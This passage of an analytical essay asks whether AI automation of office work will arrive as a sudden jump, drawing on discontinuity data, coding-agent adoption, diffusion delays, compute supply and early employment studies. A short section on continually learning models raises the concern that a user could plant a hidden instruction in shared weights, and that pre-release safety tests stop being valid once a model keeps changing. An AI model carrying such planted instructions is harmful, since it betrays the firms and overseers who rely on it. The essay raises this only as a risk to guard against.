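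Jumps also tended to come with faster growth. Grace found 15 trends whose growth rate had changed sharply, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 kelvin a year after it. The earlier arithmetic implies the same pattern for a gating capability, because once AI has it, every further improvement in its other abilities has its full effect.

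### How far the base rate applies to AI

AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so its figures are at best a loose upper bound for technology in general. In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere instead read about 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list and judged that 12 had made a big jump. He guessed that about a third of those would hold up under closer study, so he gave a technology roughly a 10% chance of ever making a large, clear jump. For technologies that do make such jumps, he put the chance at 1% per year. For AI, he raised the two figures to 30% and 2%, based on his forecasting experience rather than a calculation. Together, these imply about a 5% chance of such a jump in any given decade.

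However, a much smaller jump could still transform office work. Even the earlier example's jump from 12% to 60% of jobs was below AI Impacts' threshold for a large jump. More than half of the trends AI Impacts studied contained a jump of at least ten years' progress, although its selection method inflates this figure too.

Measuring jumps in years also makes them hard to find in a fast-moving field. If METR's time horizon doubles every four months, ten years of progress is 30 doublings, or a billionfold increase. A commenter on Sempere's post similarly calculated that, when AI projects cost about $100 million, a secret trillion-dollar project would have put AI slightly less than four years ahead of its trend.

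The two AI trends in the survey were smooth. Chess programs never jumped ahead by more than ten years' worth of progress between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that many people regard as a breakthrough, was only a few years ahead of a trend that covered only two years. Grace acknowledges that two trends are few.

Another of Sempere's commenters argued that with enough hindsight and archives, researchers can make almost any change look continuous, even the Industrial Revolution. The commenter thought it more useful to ask whether a change happened faster than people could respond. A steady rise can still be too fast for them if it is steep enough, so evidence against jumps doesn't show that employers or governments will have time to prepare.

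### Why AI Impacts expects no jump near human-level AI

On a separate page, AI Impacts reviewed the arguments for a jump near human-level AI and found none of them convincing. It wrote that page before finishing the survey, when it had confirmed only about five jumps. Grace later said that jumps were more common than she had thought.

One of these arguments is that intelligence might depend on a single simple method that nobody has found yet. AI Impacts replies that people have discovered many simple things, yet jumps have been rare. Another argument is that a company can copy a finished AI system cheaply and run it everywhere at once. But that is true of all software, and a new audio player is normally only slightly better than the one it replaces. AI Impacts thinks copying can only amplify a jump that has another cause.

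This reply is weaker for blocked jobs, because no slightly worse AI is already doing them. If AI lacked only one ability for those jobs, the first system to have it would replace people rather than a weaker AI. AI Impacts also considers whether a jump could occur when AI first becomes better than people. It answers that people vary in skill and that machines overtake them at different times on different tasks. That is a better reason to doubt a jump across the whole economy, although if many tasks required the same missing ability, those times would be closer together.

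The survey also provides some evidence that a product's usefulness jumps less often than its features do. AI Impacts distinguished features, such as a ship's size, from performance, meaning measures close to the product's purpose, such as how much cotton a worker can process in a day. Large jumps occurred in 11 of the 16 trends for features but in none of the six for performance. Nuclear weapons fit this pattern, since they released thousands of times as much energy per unit of weight as earlier explosives but were not clearly cheaper for the same destruction.

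The six trends are evidence against a jump in AI's economic value, though six is a small sample. Usefulness can also jump when performance doesn't, as when a gradual increase in a boat's range lets it reach the next island for the first time. AI Impacts expects extra spending to offset much of such a gain. But the speed of travel across the Atlantic jumped even though the *Daily Mail* had offered a large prize for flying it and several teams were competing.

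Byrnes, who expects a new learning method to replace language models, concedes in *Foom & Doom 1: Brain in a box in a basement* that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies where so much profit is at stake. His counterexamples include the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, a simple improvement that people could have made many years earlier. A commenter replied that developers could combine a new method with existing language models, which would make its arrival more gradual.

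### How in-context learning arrived

Patel argues more specifically in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that continual learning will arrive gradually. He expected AI companies to release a weak form in 2026, perhaps 5 to 10 years before a human-level one. People who used the weak form would work out how its developer had built it, and rivals would soon copy and slightly improve it. He notes that earlier supposed advantages, such as data from chatbot users, did little to keep any company ahead.

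The argument about copying is a reason to doubt that one company would leave the others behind. It doesn't imply that automation would be slow, because if competitors copied the advance, employers would have several suppliers competing on price.

Patel compares this to in-context learning. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested eight models of different sizes by putting a few examples of a task in the prompt. Larger models made better use of the examples, and their average score across many tasks rose fairly smoothly with size. On some tasks, though, the change was abrupt. The largest model got every two-digit addition right, while the second largest, with a thirteenth as many weights, got only about half right.

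GPT-3 could take in about 2,000 tokens, or a few pages of text. In 2022, Google researchers helped models learn more from prompts this short by including worked reasoning in the examples. This raised one large model's score on school maths problems from 18% to 57% without changing its weights. In February 2024, Google announced a model that could take in a million tokens. When given a grammar book and a word list for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, it learned to translate English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material.

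Context windows grew almost 500-fold in under four years, doubling about every five months. But Froger and colleagues' tests with very long histories showed that models still don't make full use of their context windows. Six years after GPT-3, in-context learning is very useful but still incomplete, as Patel's analogy requires.

Rivals also copied such advances, and did so more quickly over time. OpenAI previewed o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model with public weights four months later.

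The analogy is weaker in one respect, because teaching an employee takes more effort than trying in-context learning. In-context learning was useful even when it was weak, since a user could try a few examples and lose almost nothing if they didn't help. One reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten imagined an AI that learned 100 times more slowly than a person, needing 500 to 1,000 demonstrations of a task instead of 5 to 10, and concluded that no one could work with it.

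Suppose such an AI initially needs 1,000 demonstrations and the number halves every year. It needs 63 after four years, 31 after five and 16 after six. If the most that most employers would tolerate is between 16 and 63, almost none would use the AI for the first four years and most would become willing during the next two, even though the ability improved at a constant rate. An AI that still needed many demonstrations could earn money earlier on work common to many employers, as Cursor's models do.

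Another difference is that GPT-3's successors needed far larger computers, which took years to build. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander points out that ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, the design behind today's language models. He says developers spent most of that time scaling up. Computers that large now exist, so a company that found a better method could quickly apply it at full scale.

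### When a new method might appear

Alexander was replying to people who think AI needs a new paradigm and conclude that human-level AI must be far away. He estimates the wait with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb on which the time something has already lasted is a guide to how much longer it will last. If t years have passed since the last advance of a given size, then:

chance of another within x years = x ÷ (x + t)

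One rule estimates the wait for the next advance from the time since the last one of similar importance. Transformers are nine years old, so the rule gives a 50% chance of something equally important within nine years and a 25% chance within three. For an advance as big as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the chance is 25% within about five years. If continual learning needs only a step as big as the reasoning models of 2024, the chance is 50% within two years. The rule uses no information about the problem itself, so it mainly shows that the wait could be short even if a new method is needed.

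Alexander doesn't expect a new method to cause a jump. In his view, new methods have allowed progress to continue after more computing power stopped improving the old ones. Developers have little reason to take risks on unproven methods while the current one is still improving. If it stalls, they will try the alternatives, and progress will probably resume from the same point at about the same rate.

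That describes the general capability of models. A gating capability could still cause a jump in automation, because the number of jobs blocked only by its absence grows as the old method improves everything else. In 1919, for example, the transatlantic record jumped even though planes kept getting faster at about the same rate.

### Whether AI could shorten the wait

Kokotajlo thinks AI could compress 5 to 15 years of remaining research into one to three, with developers retraining their models more and more often. In *AI 2027*, the scenario he and his co-authors published in April 2025, a fictional company starts updating its model daily in early 2027, training each version partly on data the previous one generated.

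More frequent updates also require better methods, because each update slightly weakens older skills, and these losses compound. Developers therefore can't move from monthly to daily learning just by changing the schedule.

Faster research could make a gradual advance sudden for everyone outside the laboratory. Suppose an advance needs ten more years of research at today's speed, and research speed doubles every year. The work would take about three years, and nearly six of the ten years' worth would be done in the third year. The ability would pass through the same stages, but employers would have much less time between a version too weak to use and one that could do the job.

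Research would have to speed up about fivefold to fit 5 to 15 years into one to three. By Amdahl's law, this would require AI to take over at least 80% of the work, even if it did its share instantly. Waiting for experiments and scarce computing power counts towards the remaining 20%. Inventing learning methods may also be among the last parts that AI can do, judging by the poor results when Epoch AI asked two models to try.

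Dan Williams notes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026) that many well-informed people, including pioneers of AI, take seriously the idea that AI will soon automate most AI research. AI Impacts objects that feedback loops are common and very rarely move fast enough to dominate everything else. It adds that a loop in which AI speeds up AI research would not strictly be a discontinuity, since each step would be only a little faster than the last. But if the steps were weeks apart, employers would hardly notice the difference between such a loop and a sudden jump.

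### Coding agents after November 2025

Programming is the best recent example of AI becoming useful quickly. Simon Willison, a programmer who has followed language models closely, wrote in January 2026 that new models had crossed "an invisible capability line" in November 2025, after which they could solve many harder coding problems (Simon Willison's Weblog, 2026). Martin Fowler also treats that month as a turning point in *November Inflection* (2026). He quotes Adam Tornhill, who stopped writing code by hand in late 2025 after almost four decades of programming.

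The main new model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (2026), Willison recalls that he hadn't used Claude Code daily before Opus 4.5 because he had to correct it too often for it to be clearly faster. With Opus 4.5, the result was usually right the first time. Kalzumeus Software's *Multiagent coding is the future* (2026) describes a similar experience during a month with coding tools in late 2025, which led almost immediately to the conclusion that the way people produce software had changed, though some very talented engineers disagreed.

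Willison himself called the new models incremental improvements, in his September talk *2026 in LLMs (so far)*. The benchmarks from that time agree with him, and revenue grew faster than they did:

| Measure | Before | After | Ahead of the earlier trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% time horizon | 2 hours 17 minutes (GPT-5, August 2025) | 4 hours 49 minutes (Opus 4.5, November 2025) | about 1 month |
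| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software issues | 77.2% (Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025) | 80.9% (Opus 4.5, November 2025) | under 2 months |
| Anthropic's annualised revenue | about $9 billion (end of 2025) | over $30 billion (early April 2026) | just over 3 months |

The time-horizon comparison uses METR's 131-day doubling time. The margin of error for Opus 4.5 ran from under two hours to more than 20. For SWE-bench, the earlier trend is a straight line through Anthropic's models from May to September 2025. The company's revenue grew from about $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025. At that growth rate, it would have reached about $16 billion by early April 2026, but it rose to $30 billion. A straight-line trend would have taken more than two years longer to reach that level. Anthropic had also released another major model by then, so the November models can't account for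 all of the rise.

On the exponential trends, then, performance ran slightly ahead and revenue a few months ahead. Programmers nevertheless remember a sharp change, and a simple model of their decision shows why. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand. Giving it to an agent takes 15 minutes of instruction and checking, and if the agent fails, the programmer loses another 90 minutes cleaning up and doing the work. If the agent succeeds with probability p, then:

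expected time with the agent = 15 + (1 − p) × 90 minutes

At a success rate of 40%, using the agent takes 69 minutes on average, so the programmer works by hand. At 50% the two methods take equally long, and at 60% the agent saves nine minutes. A sensible programmer would switch from giving the agent none of these tasks to giving it all of them as it passed 50%. People remember that switch, although the time saved would grow only gradually.

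Circumstances also led many programmers to reach that point at about the same time. Fowler credits Claude Code as well as the model, and notes that people who had been too busy to experiment had time over the Christmas break. Claude Code was already nine months old when Opus 4.5 came out. If programmers had tried the new models at different times over the following year, the same improvement would have looked more gradual.

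### What Anthropic's figures add

In its October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that each engineer was contributing more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. That increase is a doubling about every four and a half months, close to the pace of METR's time horizon, so these two figures give no sign of a jump. They also measure code rather than finished work, and 45 times as much code is unlikely to be 45 times as valuable.

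Anthropic used ratings from its own models to estimate the share of its AI research and development that Claude led under human supervision. The estimate rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, doubling at least every six weeks or so.

It is hard to say whether that was a jump. If the share had taken two years to reach 1%, a further 25 points would equal 50 years of progress at that rate, but almost any growth from so low a start would give a similar result. AI Impacts leaves out measures that begin at zero for much the same reason. A count of work that Claude led could also understate earlier progress, because it might miss a project on which Claude's contribution grew from a tenth to almost half.

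Even 26% is far below what Kokotajlo's compression requires. If Claude did that share instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. Some individual tasks have sped up far more. Willison quotes a video for investors in which Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown says that its Mythos model got Claude running on AMD's chips in three days. Supporting a new kind of chip had previously taken dozens of engineers months. Brown was promoting a share sale and presumably chose a striking example.

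### Whether one ability explains the change

In November 2025, agents became more reliable at writing code, running it and reading the errors, all of which they could already do. Small gains in reliability compound over a long task. Neither the programmers' accounts nor the benchmarks point to a new ability. Opus 4.5 also did not learn on the job by changing its weights, so the largest change AI has brought to office work so far happened without continual learning. Patel could reply, however, that programmers already keep most of their knowledge in writing.

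By Willison's account, two more thresholds followed within a year. The second came in June and July 2026, when Claude Fable 5 could solve a problem through persistence once he had defined a goal and supplied the tools. The third came in September and October, when models became good at building computer games. In August, he had found that Fable 5 could produce a game that looked right but played poorly. Claude Opus 5.5 then spent 12 hours testing and rebalancing a dull strategy game of his, and he thought the result was deeply entertaining.

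In *The October inflection point for vibe game development*, Willison credits Opus 5.5 with improvements in several areas that a game needs, including 3D modelling. This looks more like several weak parts improving together, as in Kremer's function, than like the arrival of one missing ability. If a single ability had been holding back everyday programming, open-ended problem-solving and game design, one release should have made all three possible. Instead, they came with different models over about ten months. But this is one programmer's record of software work, and it can't rule out a shared obstacle in other occupations.

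The next change may come from how people combine existing models. Kalzumeus Software describes a tool that its writer now uses to direct groups of agents, running from two to more than 100 copies of Claude on one machine. He considers this as big a change as AI coding itself and says that the AI companies haven't yet made good products for it. The tool belongs to a hedge fund that he advises and that owns a large stake in Anthropic. If he is right, AI's usefulness could rise sharply again without any new ability in the underlying model.

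Coding agents haven't taken over the whole job either. In *Lenny's Podcast*, Willison says that typing the code is the only one of engineers' responsibilities he sees fading away. He says they still decide what is worth building, weigh the trade-offs and make sure the result is fast and secure.

Willison recognised the importance of Opus 4.5 in early January 2026, about six weeks after its release. In November, he was getting more done with Claude Fable 5.2 than ever, but couldn't decide whether it was a fourth turning point or another incremental improvement. Employers waiting for continual learning may likewise recognise the version that mattered only after using it for some time.

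## How fast a new ability would spread through workplaces

A programmer working alone can switch to a better coding agent the day it comes out, but a company with 3,000 programmers first has to involve its lawyers, its security staff and whoever controls the budget. The argument for sudden automation assumes that employers can use a new ability quickly, so it depends partly on how long these delays last and whether better AI would shorten them.

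### Patel and Amodei on slow adoption

Patel argued in a February 2026 interview with Amodei that "diffusion is cope". Diffusion is the economists' word for the spread of a technology, and Patel meant that people use it to excuse models that can't do the work. He said an AI would be easier to take on than a person. It could read all of a firm's messages and files in minutes, its copies could share what they knew, and the firm could make more copies of a model it had already vetted instead of risking a bad hire. Employers put up with the trouble of hiring people and pay them more than $50 trillion a year in wages. He concluded that if AI could do the same work with less trouble, they would already be buying far more of it.

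In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel borrows Byrnes's related argument that skilled and enterprising immigrants start contributing to an unfamiliar economy almost immediately, so an AI with the same abilities should too. However, immigrants join firms that already have contracts, insurance and managers for employing people, and the law is fairly clear about who is responsible when an employee makes a mistake. Much less of this exists for AI.

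Amodei described two fast exponential curves, one for what models can do and a later one for their spread through the economy. Claude Code is easy to install, yet start-ups adopt it many months before a large food company does. The large company has to put it through legal, security and compliance checks. Its senior managers have to see why the product is worth perhaps $50 million, then explain to the people below them how thousands of developers will use it. The company may also need to rewrite old software that checks code before release.

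This comparison is good evidence that some of the delay is not caused by missing abilities, because the start-up and the food company are buying the same model. But they may need it for different work. Agents often do better on a new project than inside an old and complicated system, so a large company could also be slower to adopt the model because it is less useful there.

By the end of the exchange, Patel accepted that diffusion might cause a slight slowdown, and Amodei agreed that AI had not yet reached AGI. They still disagreed about how quickly a much better system would spread. Patel expected humanlike AI to spread incredibly quickly. Amodei thought trillions of dollars in revenue might come one or two years after a "country of geniuses", or conceivably five, though he doubted it would take that long. He guessed that even such a product would grow three- to tenfold a year.

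Suppose a new ability makes a group of jobs automatable, and employers begin by using it in 1% of them. If use triples every year, it reaches all of the jobs in 4.2 years, and employers start using it in two thirds of them during the last year. If use grows tenfold every year, it reaches all of them in two years. Real adoption slows as it nears completion, which this simple calculation leaves out.

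In the earlier example, the gating capability raised the share of jobs AI could do from 12% to 60%, equal to just under 12 years of progress on an exponential trend. If employers took 4.2 years to catch up, the amount of work automated would be about 7.5 years ahead of that trend, below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. It would still be about 44 years ahead of a straight-line trend. Amodei's delays would therefore make the change easier to anticipate, but it would still happen within a few years.

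### Organisations that set the pace

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects more than capabilities do. AI might speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials would still take years because of regulations and risks to patients. Their other examples are public resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society without acting as independent agents.

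Kapoor and colleagues treat these obstacles as changeable. They ask whether regulators could speed up drug trials, and say that people who point out such obstacles too often don't consider how to reduce them. A government that wanted the benefits of AI sooner could shorten some of the delays.

Their examples come from medicine, transport and law, where mistakes can injure people or deprive them of their rights. Patel needs no outside approval to replace a video editor. If half of the 48 points of blocked jobs needed outside approval that took five years, and employers could automate the other half within a year, AI would still take over 24 points of work in that year, which would have taken 24 years at the earlier pace of one point a year. The approval delays would make the jump smaller across the whole economy, but not for people in unregulated occupations.

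### How long factories took to electrify

Between 1880 and 1930, American manufacturers switched from steam engines and waterwheels, which drove whole factories through shafts and belts, to electric motors on individual machines (Devine, *From Shafts to Wires*, 1983). Electricity supplied only just over half of their power in 1919, but nearly 80% by 1929 (David and Wright, *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, 2003).

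Factories were slow to electrify at first mostly because existing plants still worked. Their owners had little to gain by scrapping buildings designed for steam, and electricity from power stations didn't become much cheaper until about 1914 to 1917. Many firms used electric motors to turn their existing shafts, each of which drove a group of machines. In the 1920s, firms building new plants could give every machine its own motor. They no longer needed heavy overhead shafts, so they could put up lighter, single-storey buildings and arrange the machines in the order materials moved through them. They could also alter one department without stopping the whole factory.

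Attaching an electric motor to a factory's old shafts was the nearest thing to a drop-in replacement, and it brought only a small part of the eventual gain. A drop-in remote worker might follow a similar pattern. Firms could quickly install it in existing jobs and save wages, while the larger increase in output came only after somebody reorganised the work around it. In that case, the amount of work automated could rise years before productivity did.

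Slow adoption can end in a steep rise in productivity across many industries, as it did with electrification. Output per unit of labour and capital in manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups. The total gain for the decade was about 76%, which would have taken at least 57 years at the old rate.

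David and Wright give part of the credit to changes in the labour market. The United States had ended mass immigration from Europe, and real hourly wages in industry were 50 to 70% higher after 1920 than ten years earlier, so employers had more reason to reorganise. The delay is also a poor guide to how long AI will take. An office can add an AI system without waiting for a building to wear out, although it may have to wait for cheap computing power, as factories did for cheap electricity.

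### Pooling what the copies learn

Continual learning could speed up its own spread in a way that electric motors could not. If 10,000 copies of an AI each worked 2,000 hours in a year, they would gain 10,000 worker-years of experience, and their developer might be able to combine it in one model. Human employees don't gain what their counterparts at other firms learn in this way. A firm that adopted the AI late would then get one that had already done the job at thousands of other firms. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel credits the AI researcher Beren Millidge with a version of this idea in which specialised agents work and a central model periodically absorbs what they have learned.

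Pooling data across copies might make up for learning slowly. In a comment on the same essay, Kokotajlo imagines a group of agents that needs 1,000 times as much data as a person but has tens of thousands of copies collecting it. With 10,000 copies doing the same kind of work, the group would learn that work ten times as fast as one person.

Ten thousand worker-years in a single year are worth less than 250 careers of 40 years, though. Copies that negotiate supply contracts in 2027 can compare 10,000 negotiations, but none of them will know until 2030 which three-year contracts worked out well. They would also meet many of the same problems. Patel expects the first thousand AI consultants to learn a great deal and the next thousand to learn less, and he doubts that the millionth would see anything important that the others had missed. He suspects that the benefit will follow a power law:

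error = constant × (number of copies)^(−a)

Nobody has measured a, the exponent. A value of 0.1 would mean steeply diminishing returns, while 0.5 is the rate at which averaging independent measurements reduces random error. The table shows how much error would remain in each case, compared with a single copy:

| Copies sharing what they learn | Error left if a = 0.1 | Error left if a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
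| 10 | 79% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 3% |
| 1,000,000 | 25% | 0.1% |

With an exponent of 0.1, a thousandfold increase in copies only halves the error. The early copies would improve noticeably, but an employer might see little difference between an AI with a thousand customers and one with ten thousand.

Pooling also gives a copy only the knowledge that different workplaces share. If two thirds of what a new payroll clerk has to learn is the same everywhere, a copy could start out knowing that part and learn the rest at the firm. A copy working as a video editor would benefit much less if it had to learn one presenter's taste.

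Patel now expects pooling to have larger commercial effects. In December 2025 he expected rivals to imitate any advance and the returns from extra copies to shrink. By August 2026, in his predictions for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he thought the company with the best model would attract more useful work, learn more from it and pull further ahead. Continual learning would also give developers a reason to release models sooner. Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 but didn't release it to the public until June, a delay that under continual learning would have lost it four months of experience with customers. Earlier release would shorten the time between an ability existing and employers being able to buy it.

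### What clients would let an AI share

Employers may not agree to pool what an AI learns from their work. If an AI helps a bank price a takeover, the bank will not want the figure to reach the target company's advisers, who may be using the same model. Removing names wouldn't be enough. Suppose the AI learns that suppliers in some trade will usually accept a 7% discount if a buyer waits until the end of the quarter. That is a general negotiating skill, but one client may have paid to find it out and would rather its competitors didn't know.

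People carry knowledge from job to job, and confidentiality agreements generally let them use their skills elsewhere but not their employers' secrets. A shared model would hold what it had learned from thousands of clients, and nobody could easily tell from its weights which secrets it held. The developer might instead put general lessons into the shared model and keep each client's details in a separate adapter. Chen and colleagues found that general lessons had longer-lasting benefits than specific ones, so the lessons that are safest to share may often be the most useful.

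If returns diminish as steeply as an exponent of 0.1 implies, refusals would also do little harm. If only 1,000 of 10,000 copies could share what they learned, the error would be about 26% higher than if all of them did. With an exponent of 0.5, the error would be more than three times as high. Refusals would do more harm in a field with only a few employers, such as jet engine design, where one firm might hold a large share of the relevant experience.

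Patel expects developers to press firms for permission to train models on their sessions. In the same predictions for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he suggests that developers may subsidise customers who agree, or withhold the best models from firms that refuse. Firms would have another reason to hesitate, since changing supplier would mean losing an AI with months of knowledge about the organisation and training a new one from scratch. The developer could then charge much more. Today a programmer can start a project with one company's agent and finish it with another's, so a firm risks little by trying one.

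### Computing capacity and cost

Even if every employer wanted the new AI at once, developers might not have the computers to run it. Amodei told Patel that data centres take a year or two to build or reserve, so a company has to order capacity before it knows the demand. He said Anthropic would go bankrupt if it bought enough for $1 trillion of revenue and earned $800 billion. He therefore orders less than his forecasts of progress would justify and accepts that Anthropic may be unable to serve everyone.

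Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The capacity to run agents has grown faster, mainly because newer chips are better suited to running them. In a companion estimate, *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (November 2026), Epoch AI counts all chips sold to date and expects growth in the capacity to run agents to slow.

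Suppose a gating capability arrived when the world's chips could run enough copies for only 5% of the blocked jobs. Capacity would have to grow 20-fold to cover all of them, which would take about two years if it grew 4.6-fold a year, and about three years and three months if it grew 2.5-fold a year. The 5% is only an illustration. The actual share would depend on how much computation the new AI needed for an hour of work, which nobody can know before it exists.

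Developers could free some capacity immediately by training less. In a 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel estimates that 30 to 50% of their computing power goes to serving users. Moving the rest to customers would double or triple the number of copies, but only once. It would also stop work on the next model, and a system that learned continually would need some of that computing power for its own updates.

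A shortage of chips would push up prices, and AI would go first to the jobs where an hour of work is worth the most. The value of AI could then jump as soon as the ability arrived, while the amount of work automated rose with the supply of chips. If the ability arrived gradually, as Patel expects, developers would have time to see demand coming and order more chips.

A model that everyone shares often already costs much less per task than a person, as it did on the Remote Labor Index. An AI with separate weights for each employer could cost much more, because chips work efficiently when they answer many requests at once with the same weights. Patel estimates in his August predictions for the Dwarkesh Podcast that a model such as DeepSeek V3 needs more than 2,400 simultaneous requests to use the chips fully. One person using a private set of weights might need over 100 times as much computing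 power for the same work. If the shared model cost 50 cents per hour of work, the private one would then cost $50 per hour, which is more than many office workers earn.

A large firm with thousands of agents could use its own weights heavily enough to avoid this penalty. But large firms take the longest to approve new software, by Amodei's account, and the start-ups that adopt early would pay the most per task. Adapters could remove much of the problem, since customers would still share the main weights. The cost of spreading the ability therefore depends on whether an adapter is large enough to hold what a worker learns about one job.

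### Models that change after testing

Safety tests would also slow the spread, because a developer normally tests a model once, before releasing it. Choi's warning that such tests may stop being valid applies to employers too. If a bank takes six weeks to approve a model that changes every night, the approved version will be 42 updates old when the bank starts using it. The bank could freeze that version, but its AI would then stop learning.

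More frequent testing would help only if the tests missed very few serious faults. Suppose each update has a 1 in 1,000 chance of introducing a serious fault that the tests miss. With four updates a year, the chance of at least one such fault is about 0.4%. With an update on each of 250 working days, it is 22%. The fault would also reach every firm that shared the model, whereas one employee's bad habit usually stays in one office.

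Some faults might be deliberate. In the Dwarkesh Podcast predictions, Patel asks how a developer that combines lessons from many users would stop one of them from planting a hidden instruction. He notes that almost all current methods for making AI behave well assume fixed weights, and proposes that governments inspect developers every month or quarter instead of concentrating on release.

Amodei suggested to the columnist Ross Douthat in February 2026 that one way to make AI safe might be to leave out continual learning, which he doubted AI needed. He said that fixed weights make agents easier to keep safe, because millions of copies meet different situations but all remain the same model, and that continual learning would bring new problems. He thought an international agreement to avoid one particular path of development had a better chance than a general halt, although he remained sceptical.

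Anthropic was working on continual learning at the time, so this was hardly a commitment. Developers would lose little by forgoing it if Amodei is right that long contexts can provide most of the same benefits. But if Patel is right, they would give up the ability that opens most office jobs to AI, and any company that broke the agreement would gain a great deal.

### Employment up to the summer of 2026

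Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for early effects of AI on jobs using records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. After controlling for firm-wide changes, they found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 16% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. Employment of experienced workers in the same occupations held steady. The losses were concentrated where AI automates work rather than helping people do it.

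The three economists revised *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* in August 2026, with data up to June. 冷眸 (2026) reports in *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”*, published on the Chinese business site Huxiu, that the gap for young workers widened from about 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. These figures use a simpler measure than the earlier 16%. The gap came mostly from firms hiring fewer people rather than dismissing them. Brynjolfsson told the Washington Post that there was "still no sign of economy-wide job destruction", according to Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026).

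If the gap opened when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, it widened by about 5.6 points a year until July 2025, and then by about 4.4 points a year until June 2026. Those figures show no jump, even though coding agents became much more useful during the later period. But the start date is a guess. As 冷眸 explains, some of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use, and the gap shrinks when the economists take education into account. It is also larger in ADP's records than in some national surveys.

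Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for a sudden change in unemployment among recent graduates. They compared June, July and August 2026 with earlier summers, using the monthly household survey behind the official American unemployment rate. Unemployment among recent graduates did not spike, and did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. A broader rate that included people who wanted a job but had stopped looking was nearly two percentage points higher, but it did not rise significantly either. They found some sign of higher unemployment in occupations that can be done remotely, the kind of work a drop-in remote worker would take first.

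These results can be consistent with the ADP figures. Graduates who can't find work as programmers may take other jobs, which would reduce young people's employment in exposed occupations without raising their unemployment rate. Total employment can also hide losses. *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) separates the growth that AI brings to a whole firm from its effect on the tasks of each type of worker. If a firm's output grew by 10% and it needed 20% fewer junior staff but the same number of senior staff per unit of output, it would employ 12% fewer juniors and 10% more seniors.

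Evidence from other countries is mixed. *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, October 2026) reports that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, but total employment has not discernibly fallen. *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026) reports that Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, so something other than AI must explain at least part of the decline.

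None of these studies can test how fast employers would adopt an AI that learned on the job, because no such AI was on sale. Even if the O-ring account is right, employment should stay healthy until one is. The studies do suggest that firms would at first adjust by not replacing staff who leave. A firm that loses 20% of its staff every year and replaces none of them will have about half as many after three years, without dismissing anyone. If most employers did this, even a sudden advance in AI would take several years to have its full effect on employment.

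The difference between young and experienced workers also fits Patel's diagnosis. Firms may keep senior staff because they remember how the organisation works, which current AI can't learn. Employers might also keep them for other reasons, such as the cost of dismissing them. If AI did learn on the job, that memory would protect senior staff less, and their employment should begin to fall as young people's has. The fall would appear in payroll records fairly soon, since the August revision already included data from June.
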